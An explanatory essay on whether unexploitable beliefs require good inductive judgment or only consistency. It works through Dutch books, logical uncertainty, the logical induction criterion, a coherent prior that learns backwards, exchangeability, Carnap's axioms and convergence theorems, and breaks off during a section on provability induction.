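# Does being unexploitable require good inductive judgment, or only consistency?

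## What does it mean for beliefs to be unexploitable?

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that a claim is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies which credences can reasonably go together and how they should change with new evidence. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, developed one of its oldest tests. They treated a person's credences as prices for bets and asked whether an opponent could use those prices to win money for certain. If so, something is wrong with the person's credences.

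This seems to test only consistency, or how well a set of beliefs fits together. Good reasoning seems to take more. Someone who has seen the sun rise ten thousand times and still gives even odds on tomorrow's sunrise may be consistent but is a poor judge. Could a better betting test catch that failing too? This question became more pressing when *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a betting test that a computer program can pass, and showed that a program that passes it must also learn sensibly in many ways. The new test is easiest to understand as a repair of the older one.

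### Credences as prices

Suppose a share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow then corresponds to a price of 70 cents, and whoever posts that price is willing to both buy and sell shares at it.

In a coin toss, a reasoner might price heads and tails at 1/3 each. A bettor could then buy one share of each for a total of 2/3 of a dollar. The coin must land heads or tails, so exactly one share pays out.

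| Bettor's gain, in dollars | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads share, bought at 1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| Tails share, bought at 1/3 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| Both together | +1/3 | +1/3 |

The bettor gains a third of a dollar from the reasoner whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together guarantee the agent a loss. The agent also faces a sure loss if the prices sum to more than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. At stakes of 100 dollars, the agent pays 75 dollars for one bet and 30 for the other, collects 100 from whichever wins, and loses 5 dollars either way. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the prices sum to exactly 1.

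The same trick works against any violation of the laws of probability. Under those laws, no credence is negative, every tautology (a sentence true by its logical form alone) has credence 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and B when the two exclude each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to turn a violation of each law into a sure loss. Kemeny and Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss against credences that obey the laws. De Finetti called credences "coherent" if no Dutch book can be made against them. Coherence can therefore mean either obeying the laws of probability or being immune to finite Dutch books, since the two are equivalent.

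Odd beliefs don't by themselves lose anyone money, because the agent can decline to bet. An opponent able to force a loss could also reverse every bet and give the agent a sure gain, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books uses against crude versions of the argument. It seems better to read the loss as a symptom of inconsistent beliefs. In the example, a heads share and a tails share together are worth exactly 1 dollar, but the reasoner has priced the pair at 67 cents. In what follows, the reasoner must trade with anyone at its posted prices, so every flaw in those prices leads to a loss.

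### Why coherence asks too much about logic

Coherence demands far more of beliefs about mathematics than of beliefs about coins. Someone who knows the definition of π but hasn't done the calculation may doubt that its 87,653rd digit is a 7. They can reduce that doubt by thinking more, but not by observing the outside world. This is logical uncertainty, doubt about what already follows from the things one knows, and Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit to show that the laws of probability don't allow it. Under those laws, if A entails B, the credence in A cannot exceed the credence in B. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same reasoning requires a credence of 0 that it is a 7.

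A credence of 1/10 seems sensible here, but it is incoherent whether the claim is true or false. Yuan (2016) gives the general reason in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Coherence requires equal credence in equivalent sentences, and once the axioms are certain, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth. A coherent reasoner must therefore already give every theorem probability 1, so it could never learn one.

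Suppose an agent will buy or sell a bet that the digit is a 7 for 10 cents. A bookie who has calculated the digit can buy the bet if it is a 7 and sell it if it is not, and is certain to profit. As the philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990, the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not. When an agent has to post odds on a sentence that must be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, any price strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a loss to an informed opponent, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 has a chance of being right. This is perverse, because a price in between may be the one that fits the agent's evidence.

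We ordinarily think it reasonable to be uncertain about a logical truth we haven't yet verified. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year logic student who must find out whether Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a tautology. The student fills in a truth table and grows more confident with each of its four rows. This is not irrational, but the classical test counts any credence below 1 as a mistake from the start. More time would not make the classical standard achievable in general, because no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, mentions a program in a similar position, which can read another program's source code and needs graded confidence about whether the other will cooperate before any proof is available.

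In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a repair to the classical test, which everyone fails. The classical test looks for a loss in every logically possible world. Hacking's version considers only the worlds that the particular agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. The student who has not finished the truth table has not yet ruled out every world where Peirce's Law fails, so a bet against the law is not yet a sure loss. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, report the related idea that a limited agent should be tested only against a bookie on a par with it. They also report a serious objection from Eells. If the bookie knows no more than the agent, an agent who simply fails to notice an incoherence passes the test, however glaring the incoherence. Hacking's version may therefore be a test that nobody fails.

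### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep Hacking's two adjustments but make both independent of the agent. A public record of proofs determines which worlds still count as possible, and a limit on computing time determines which bettors count. They also require the bettor's gain to grow without limit.

The record is a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the sentences proved by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the counting numbers. The market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's price on day n for a share in the sentence φ. All prices are fractions between 0 and 1. A "day" is only a stage in the process, so the reasoner may compute for as long as it likes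 before posting that day's prices.

A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, makes everything in Dₙ true, and respects the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if". For instance, it makes "A and B" true exactly when it makes both A and B true. It need not respect other logical connections. It treats "every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes" as a single unit, so it can make that sentence true and "28 is a sum of two primes" false until the deductive process reveals the connection. Many plausible worlds are therefore impossible. The definition allows them because a computer can check whether a finite part of a world fits Dₙ, but not whether it hides a deep contradiction.

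Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) argue in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that a market that paid out only on proof would estimate provability instead of truth. If a sentence is independent, meaning that the theory neither proves nor refutes it, then neither the sentence nor its denial would ever pay. Both prices would sink to 0, although one of the two must be true. Valuing shares by plausible worlds instead keeps the sum of the two prices at 1. But they also see it as a drawback that this method makes no direct use of the logic of "all" and "some", and so has no built-in relation between a general claim and its instances.

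The bettors are traders. A trader is a betting strategy that produces, for each day, a list of sentences with the number of shares to buy or sell in each, where the numbers can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate one day's order as follows:

| Sentence | Market price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 |
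| Goldbach's conjecture (the claim about even numbers above) | 98 cents | sell 1 |

The order costs 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars, and its value differs between plausible worlds. Once the deductive process has revealed that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth 4 dollars in every plausible world and the denial is worth nothing. The trader is then ahead by 1.53 dollars in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and by 0.53 dollars in worlds where it is true. Before then, 1 + 1 = 2 is false in some plausible worlds, and in the worst of them the trader is down 6.47 dollars.

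Traders work under two restrictions. First, they must be efficient, which means a computer can work out their daily trades in time polynomial in the day number: the steps needed on day n grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and a tighter limit would only require the prices to be unexploitable by fewer traders. Second, the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so no trader can buy at 49.9 cents and switch abruptly to selling at 50. This restriction is needed because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and therefore underpriced, and otherwise it is false and overpriced. A trader who could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit at every price the reasoner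 might post. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

Exploitation can now be defined exactly. Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the trader's net worth after n days as a world W values it: cash received, less cash spent, plus 1 dollar for each share held in a sentence true in W, less 1 dollar for each such share sold. Collect these values over every day and every world that was plausible on that day:

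{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above. This means the trader never risks losing more than some fixed sum, while its potential gains have no limit.

A trader can exploit a market that keeps "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose the trader buys one share a day and the deductive process reveals the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent 49.50 dollars, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world, so its net worth could be as low as −49.50 dollars, the lowest it ever gets. From day 100, each share is worth a full dollar in every plausible world. The trader is 50 dollars up that day and gains another 50 cents every day after, reaching 500 dollars on day 1,000.

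The same strategy does not count as exploitation if the deductive process never settles the sentence. After n days, the trader is n/2 dollars ahead in one plausible world and n/2 dollars behind in another. Its possible gains are unbounded, but its possible losses are too, and this disqualifies it. A trader who wins a million dollars in the first week and then stops doesn't exploit the beliefs either, because beliefs can lose any finite amount and still count as unexploitable.

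The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the sequence of prices, and any sequence that meets it for a given deductive process is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the criterion as a weakening of the classical ban on Dutch books. The criterion allows for the student with the truth table, because a trader can win only a bounded amount from someone who is wrong about Peirce's Law for an afternoon. If the student stayed wrong forever, the trader's winnings could grow without bound, so the criterion also avoids the laxity that Eells found in Hacking's criterion.

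The central theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their proof gives an algorithm that sets each day's prices so that a growing pool of traders can gain almost nothing by trading at them. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that a machine can meet this weakened standard, whereas no machine can achieve full coherence about arithmetic.

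### Where the prices end up

The prices of a logical inductor do not wander forever. For each sentence φ they converge to a limit, the limiting credence P∞(φ). The argument is a good first specimen of how a fact about prices follows from the absence of a winning trader. Suppose the price of some sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40, wait, and sell it once the price passed 60. Each round earns at least 20 cents. The trader never holds more than one share, so it never has more than 40 cents at risk, and it needs no forecast of when the next swing will come. Its winnings would grow without limit. A logical inductor allows no such trader, so the swings must die out. (The full proof smooths the orders to make them continuous.)

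A logical inductor's prices may break the laws of probability on any given day, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its limiting credences, P∞, obey them and so are coherent in the classical sense. When the deductive process covers a consistent theory, P∞ gives every theorem of the theory credence 1 and every refutable sentence credence 0. If two sentences are mutually exclusive, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. The proof again works by finding a trader who could exploit any violation. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, for example, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then make about 5 cents a share every day, forever.

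The value of P∞ is therefore fixed for any sentence that is eventually proved or disproved, which leaves freedom only over independent sentences. For these, the limiting credence resembles what Bayesians call a prior, the credence a reasoner has before seeing any evidence, because no proof will ever correct it.

### Four meanings of good judgment

"Good inductive judgment" can mean at least four separate things, and each needs its own test against the criterion, because proving that the criterion guarantees some of them does not show that it guarantees the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen requirements that philosophers and logicians have proposed for a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, and several of these are versions of what people ordinarily mean by good induction.

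Some proposed rules limit which starting credences count as sensible. A minimal one, Cromwell's law, reserves credences of 0 and 1 for claims that logic settles. Bayesians who want a stronger constraint sometimes add a principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology describes a long dispute over whether a reasoner who is already coherent must follow any such rule. Subjective Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible.

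Learning from patterns is about how a reasoner responds to results. If about a tenth of the known digits of π are 7s and nobody has a quick way to predict the next one, a good reasoner should come to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents for large n. A reasoner could start with strange credences and still do this well, as long as it eventually used the results to correct them.

Generalizing from instances to a rule requires more than expecting the next case to fit. The logician Haim Gaifman stated this requirement precisely in 1964: as a reasoner sees more and more of the cases that fall under a universal claim, and in the end all of them, its credence in the claim should approach 1. Someone might fail this requirement even though they predict each case correctly. For example, they might be nearly certain that each even number greater than 2 they come to will be a sum of two primes,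 but forever keep a credence of 0.3 that all such numbers are.

The last idea is a preference for simple hypotheses, which philosophers call Ockham's razor. It matters most when several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Any finite set of data fits a simple rule and also countless complicated ones that agree with it so far but differ later. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff built the preference into a formal theory of prediction that gives more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A reasoner without this preference might match the observed frequencies perfectly and still expect future data to follow one of the complicated rules.

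## Does ordinary coherence rule out learning backwards from experience?

A reasoner can be coherent and still learn backwards from experience, which looks like the opposite of good inductive judgment. Suppose a device prints a string of bits, and the first ten are all 1s. Most people would expect another 1. A reasoner who learned backwards would treat each 1 as a sign that the next bit will be 0, and would grow surer of this as the run went on. Gamblers who think black is "due" after ten reds reason in much the same way.

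### The theorem of Ramsey and de Finetti

By the Ramsey-de Finetti theorem, degrees of belief are coherent if and only if they satisfy the laws of probability. Gillies proves both directions for each law in *The subjective theory*, largely following de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

The law that matters most for learning is about conditional bets. A conditional bet on B given A is a bet on B that both sides call off, returning all stakes, if A turns out false. Its price is the reasoner's credence in B given A. The multiplication law requires that

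P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose a reasoner prices "the first bit is 1" at 1/2, and "the second bit is 1, given that the first is" at 1/3. The price of "both are 1" then has to be 1/6. If the reasoner posts 1/4 instead, a bettor can do this:

| Bettor's gain, in dollars | First bit 0 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a share in "both are 1" at 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | −3/4 |
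| Buy a conditional share at 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| Buy a third of a share in "the first is 1" for 1/6 | −1/6 | +1/6 | +1/6 |
| All together | +1/12 | +1/12 | +1/12 |

Conversely, if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets guarantees the bettor a gain. When each possible outcome is weighted by the reasoner's credence in it, every bet costs exactly its average payoff, so the bettor's average gain is zero. That average would be above zero if the bettor came out ahead in every outcome.

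Waiting and trading again after a few bits have appeared doesn't help the bettor, as long as the reasoner updates by conditionalization, which means that on learning A, its new credence in B equals its old credence in B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books credits Brian Skyrms with the proof that such a reasoner is also safe over time. The entry adds a condition from Gallow (2019) that the things the reasoner might learn must exclude one another and cover every case. "The next bit is 0" and "the next bit is 1" meet that condition.

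The proof works equally well for every set of prices that obeys the laws of probability, so it gives no reason to prefer one set over another. The full English title of de Finetti's paper is "Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources", and Gillies thinks the title captures the position well. Coherence requires credences to obey the laws, but a wide range of credences do, and the individual has to settle on a set within that range.

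### Ramsey's two logics

Ramsey had already separated consistency from good inductive judgment in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He placed the laws of probability in what he called the logic of consistency, which is about whether a person's degrees of belief fit together. The logic of truth is about which habits of thought are likely to lead to true beliefs.

Ramsey considered the habit of concluding that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Someone whose credence is far from that proportion has a bad habit but may still be consistent. Ramsey treated induction as a habit too, and thought it reasonable because, in the world as it is, it mostly leads to true opinions.

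If Ramsey was right, a reasoner could pass every test in the logic of consistency and still fail badly in the logic of truth, and such a reasoner is easy to construct.

### A coherent prior that learns backwards

Suppose that after seeing k ones among the first n bits, a reasoner's credence that the next bit is 1 is

(n − k + 1) / (n + 2).

Before any bits appear, this is 1/2. After ten ones in a row, n and k are both 10 and the credence is 1/12. After a hundred ones, it is 1/102. The formula is Laplace's rule of succession with the 0s and 1s swapped. Laplace's rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten ones. A third reasoner might be certain that the bits are tosses of a fair coin. Its credence that the next bit is a 1 stays at 1/2 even after a million ones, so it never learns anything from the bits.

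To check that the backward rule is coherent, we need to turn its predictions into credences for whole strings. The credence in a string is the product of the credences in each bit given the bits before it. This is the chain rule, which is the multiplication law applied repeatedly. For three ones, the backward rule gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24.

| | Laplace's rule | Fair coin | Backward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
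| Credence in 111 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| Credence in 110 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Credence in 101 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Credence in 011 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Credence in ten ones | 1/11 | 1/1,024 | 1/39,916,800 |
| Next bit is 1, after ten ones | 11/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

Credences built this way automatically obey the laws. At every step the credence in a 1 lies between 0 and 1, and the credence in a 0 is the remainder. The credence in any string is therefore the sum of the credences in its two one-bit extensions. For example, the backward rule gives 1/24 to 111 and 1/8 to 110, which add up to the 1/6 it gives to 11. The empty string has credence 1, so the credences in all strings of a given length sum to 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses these two conditions to define a probability measure on infinite sequences of bits. The backward rule meets them, so by the theorem nobody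 can make a Dutch book against it.

The backward rule is even correct for some devices. Suppose an urn starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 0, and each time we draw a ball, we return it with a new ball of the *opposite* mark. After k ones in n draws, the urn holds n − k + 1 balls marked 1 out of n + 2, so the chance of drawing a 1 next is what the backward rule predicts. If each new ball has the *same* mark as the one drawn, the chances follow Laplace's rule. Someone who knew which urn they faced would be right to use the matching rule, but we can't work out which urn we face from coherence alone.

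Conditionalization doesn't correct the backward reasoner, because it only removes possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest. After ten ones, the only eleven-bit strings still possible are eleven ones and ten ones followed by a 0. The reasoner initially thought the second was eleven times as likely as the first, and that ratio doesn't change, because the evidence fits both equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology makes the same point about ravens. After a hundred black ravens, a coherent reasoner's credence that the next will be black may go up, stay the same or go down, depending entirely on the prior.

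A bettor who keeps buying shares that pay out if the next bit is 1 will do very well if the 1s keep coming. These winnings count against the reasoner under the logical induction criterion but not under classical coherence, because the next bit might have been a 0, so the bettor's gain was never guaranteed.

### Exchangeability

De Finetti knew that coherence alone would not produce learning, so he looked for a natural judgment that would and settled on exchangeability. A reasoner's credences are exchangeable if the credence in a string depends only on how many ones and zeros it contains, not on their order, so that 110, 101 and 011 all get the same credence. Laplace's rule and the fair-coin prior are both exchangeable, but the backward rule gives 110 a credence of 1/8 and 011 a credence of 1/6. That difference does not allow a Dutch book. A bettor who buys a share in 110 and sells one in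 011 collects 1/24 of a dollar up front, but owes a dollar if 011 comes up.

De Finetti's representation theorem shows how much exchangeability adds. If a reasoner's credences are exchangeable over an infinite sequence, they are the same as those of someone who thinks the bits are independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias θ and who has a prior μ over that bias. The credence in any particular string with k ones among n bits is

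∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

This rules out learning backwards. The credence that the first bit is 1 is the average of θ under μ, and the credence that the first two bits are both 1 is the average of θ². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so seeing a 1 first never lowers the credence that the second bit is 1. The same argument applies after any run of earlier bits. However, the result depends on the sequence being infinite. If someone draws without replacement from a bag of five red and five black balls, every order of a given set of colours is equally likely, but each red ball drawn makes the next one less likely to be red.

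Exchangeability doesn't guarantee that the reasoner learns anything. For example, the fair-coin prior is exchangeable, but its μ puts all its weight on θ = 1/2. *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (2013) states the converse of de Finetti's theorem, that every choice of μ yields exchangeable credences, so we still have to choose one. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes de Finetti's theorem as a solution to Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past, since under mild conditions the reasoner's credences about θ concentrate around the observed frequency. It also notes that the theorem leaves the choice of μ open.

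The choice of μ determines, among other things, whether the reasoner can generalize. Laplace's rule corresponds to spreading μ evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. Before any bits are seen, it gives n ones in a row a credence of 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so it gives "every bit is a 1" a credence of exactly 0. That credence stays at 0 however many ones appear, even as a reasoner who follows the rule becomes nearly certain that the next bit will be a 1. If a reasoner instead puts half of μ on θ = 1 and spreads the other half evenly, its credence that every bit is a 1 after seeing n ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten.

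Ignoring order also prevents a reasoner from learning some simple patterns. Suppose the bits run 010101… forever. An exchangeable reasoner must always give "the next two bits are 01" the same credence as "the next two bits are 10". The two can't both happen, so neither credence can ever exceed 1/2, and the reasoner never learns the pattern. De Finetti studied a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, in which order is irrelevant only among trials of the same type. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) uses it to model learning by analogy between types. A reasoner can learn the alternation if we sort the bits by whether they follow a 0 or a 1, but someone has to choose how to sort them.

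Exchangeability can still be a good assumption. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that for de Finetti it expresses the information a person has, not a physical property of the sequence. Someone who sees no reason to care about the order of some coin tosses may well judge them exchangeable, but someone who thinks the second urn is in use, which adds a ball of the opposite mark, should not judge its draws exchangeable.

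### Carnap's further axioms

Rudolf Carnap, the German-American philosopher who tried to build a logic of induction, went further and made symmetries of this kind into axioms. One of them was that swapping the names of individuals in a sentence should not change its prior credence, which amounts to exchangeability. Another treats the possible outcomes alike. A third is the sufficientness postulate, which comes from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson: the credence that the next case will be of a given type depends only on how many cases there have been and how many were of that type. With three or more possible outcomes, these conditions and a few technical ones leave a single family of rules. For bits the postulate adds nothing to exchangeability, and Carnap had to assume the form of the rule outright:

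(k + λ/2) / (n + λ).

The number λ measures how slowly the reasoner learns. If λ is 2, the rule is Laplace's. If λ is 2,000, ten ones in a row raise the credence in another 1 only from 0.5 to about 0.502. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches the fair-coin prior. No axiom fixes λ, and Carnap treated the choice as partly a practical matter, like choosing a tool.

Carnap's axioms exclude the backward rule through the symmetries he built into them, but a reasoner can reject those axioms without violating any law of probability. The axioms also assume exchangeability, so a reasoner who follows them ignores the order of the bits and can't learn that they alternate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later developed this weakness into a general argument against Carnap's programme.

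### Theorems about the long run

Perhaps the prior doesn't matter much because evidence eventually outweighs it. The best-known theorem to this effect, by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962), requires the reasoner's prior to dominate the true source of the data, meaning that anything with a positive chance of happening gets a positive credence. If it does, the reasoner's predictions converge to the true chances, with probability 1 according to the source. Sterkenburg applies the theorem to a prior that mixes a list of hypotheses and gives some weight to each. If any hypothesis on the list is true, the reasoner will eventually predict as well as someone who knew it from the start.

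A tiny weight on another hypothesis can be enough to override the backward rule. Suppose the backward reasoner gives one part in a million of its credence to the hypothesis that every bit is a 1, and leaves the rest with the backward rule. Ten ones have probability 1 under the new hypothesis and about one in 40 million under the backward rule, so after seeing them the reasoner's credence that all the bits are ones is about 98 percent. But if the eleventh bit is a 0, that hypothesis is ruled out, and the reasoner immediately returns to predicting backwards.

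Without that sliver of credence there is no recovery. The unmixed backward rule gives n ones a credence of 1 divided by 2 × 3 × … × (n + 1), which shrinks to 0 very fast, so it rules out an endless run of ones from the start. If the run happens anyway, the theorem doesn't apply, and the reasoner's predictions get worse forever. (Domination is sufficient for good predictions but not necessary. Laplace's rule also gives the endless run a credence of 0, and its predictions still converge to 1.)

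We can't require every reasoner to give positive credence to each individual infinite sequence of bits. At most ten sequences can have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive credence. Since there are uncountably many sequences, every prior gives zero credence to almost all of them individually. It is a substantive assumption that the true sequence is not one of these.

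Related theorems show that, under suitable conditions, two reasoners with different priors must each be certain that their credences will merge as they share more and more evidence. Some subjective Bayesians say this is all the objectivity that science needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several worries about this view, including that the reasoners' certainty doesn't guarantee that their credences will merge, and that merging may take too long to matter. The backward rule makes me think the first worry is more serious.

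A reasoner who learns backwards by always favouring whichever bit has come up less often is certain that ones and zeros will even out in the end, and that its predictions will then settle near 1/2. An endless run of ones would refute both beliefs, but the reasoner gives that run probability zero.

The merging theorems also require countable additivity, which extends the addition law to infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities. Dutch book arguments that use only finitely many bets don't establish it. De Finetti rejected it, partly because it forbids spreading credence evenly over all the positive whole numbers. Gillies disagrees with him, citing Jon Williamson's argument that violating countable additivity exposes someone to a Dutch book if we allow infinitely many bets and require that only a finite amount of money changes hands. Even if Williamson is right, his argument doesn't rule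 out the backward rule, which extends to a countably additive measure over infinite sequences.

### Is induction justified only relative to a prior?

Many Bayesians accept all this and conclude that rationality requires coherent credences and updating by conditionalization but does not dictate a prior. Sterkenburg calls this the "Bayesian establishment view." On this view, the prior expresses a person's inductive assumptions. It has to be restrictive, so it suits some circumstances and not others, and it has no absolute justification. Inductive conclusions can therefore be justified only relative to a prior.

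Colin Howson defended a version of this view in *Hume's Problem* (2000) by comparing probability with deductive logic. A valid argument can have absurd premises, and it isn't the job of logic to supply better ones. For Howson, priors are like premises, and the laws of probability only govern what follows from them. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) sees this as an advantage, because assumptions such as exchangeability are needed whatever one's philosophy, and a subjective theory at least makes them visible.

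Sterkenburg notes that de Canson (2025) disputes both the view's historical pedigree and its success as an answer to Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the comparison with logic because people have built substantive theories on top of deductive logic. Even if probability is a kind of logic, there may likewise be a substantive theory of good priors to build on top of it.

Objective Bayesians hold that a rational prior must be free from bias as well as coherent, and they usually start from the principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities. With a symmetrical die and no other information, they think we *ought* to give each face a credence of 1/6, whereas a subjective Bayesian would say only that we may. But whether an even spread lets us learn from experience depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we spread credence evenly over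 all strings of three bits, each gets 1/8, and we have the fair-coin prior, under which we never learn. If we spread it evenly over the possible numbers of ones (none, one, two or three) and then evenly over the strings within each group, 111 gets 1/4 and 110 gets 1/12. This is Laplace's rule, under which we do learn.

Roger White (2010) replies that in puzzles of this kind the principle may be sound and one of our judgments of symmetry mistaken. Perhaps our evidence is symmetrical between the numbers of ones but not between the strings, or the reverse. This is a fair defence of the principle, but we still have to decide which judgment is right, and coherence doesn't help with that either.

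Skyrms explains in his textbook *Choice and Chance* that induction's good record, and the bad record of its opposite, won't persuade anyone who reasons backwards consistently. They would take their method's long history of failure as a reason to expect it to succeed next time. Ramsey had already conceded in 1926 that we can't prove to a person without the habit of induction that they are wrong, or prove to someone who doubts their own memory that it is trustworthy.

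## What learning does resistance to efficient traders force?

The reasoner who learns backwards is safe from Dutch books, but a trader can still exploit it by betting repeatedly. Suppose its device prints only 1s, and the deductive process reveals each bit the day after the reasoner prices it. Every day, a trader buys one share in "today's bit is a 1". The first share costs 1/2 of a dollar, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on, because each new 1 makes the reasoner more confident that a 0 is coming.

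| Day | Price | Total paid | Worst plausible net worth | Best plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 | +0.17 | +1.17 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.08 | +0.92 | +1.92 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.02 | +6.98 | +7.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.20 | +94.80 | +95.80 |

The last two columns always differ by a dollar, because only the newest share is still open. Once the tenth bit is known, the trader has paid about 2.02 dollars and collected 10. The trader exploits the reasoner's prices, because its worst plausible position was −1/2, on the first day, and its gains have no limit.

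This is still not a Dutch book, because on day 1 it was possible that every bit would be 0. But exploitation is judged each day using only the worlds that are still plausible. By day 10, these all agree with the nine bits already revealed, so the first nine shares are worth a dollar each in all of them. Because trading never ends, a steady profit adds up without limit.

Whether a trader can exploit the backward reasoner therefore depends on the actual bits. If they came from the urn that gains a ball of the opposite mark after each draw, the backward prices would equal the true chances and no trader could expect a profit. But if a fast program can predict the stream, a trader can use it to buy the right bit every day. The backward rule gives a high price only to whichever bit has been rarer so far, and if that bit kept coming, it would stop being the rarer one. The price of the right bit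 therefore can't settle near 1, and the trader keeps getting chances to buy it for well below 1.

The trader who buys a share in 1 every day also profits from some reasoners whose beliefs move toward the truth. Its profit on each share is a dollar minus the price.

| Reasoner facing endless 1s | Price on day n | Trader's profit from 10 shares | From 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward rule | 1/(n + 1) | 7.98 | 993.51 |
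| Certain of a fair coin | 1/2 | 5.00 | 500.00 |
| Laplace's rule | n/(n + 1) | 2.02 | 6.49 |
| Half on "every bit is a 1", half on Laplace's rule | 1 − 1/(n + 1)² | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Under Laplace's rule the gaps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink to 0, but their sum grows without limit, so the trader exploits even a reasoner whose predictions converge to the truth. In the last row the gaps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the trader never makes more than about 64 cents.

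For any coherent reasoner that updates by conditionalization, the product of its daily prices is its initial credence in the whole run of 1s. An infinite product of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is positive exactly when their differences from 1 have a finite sum. So this trader's winnings are bounded if and only if the reasoner initially had positive credence that every bit would be a 1, which classical coherence does not require.

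### Theorems with distant proofs

In the stream of 1s, each answer arrives the next day, but in mathematics it may take far longer. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. The theory can still prove it for any particular input n, because one can run the program and record the result. If the program is slow, that proof may not appear until long after day n.

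Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns such patterns anyway. Their theorem, which they call provability induction, concerns any list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out efficiently:

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the list contains refutable sentences instead, the prices go to 0. Writing down "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick even when running the program is slow, so the theorem applies to the example, even if the nth proof takes 10ⁿ days to appear.

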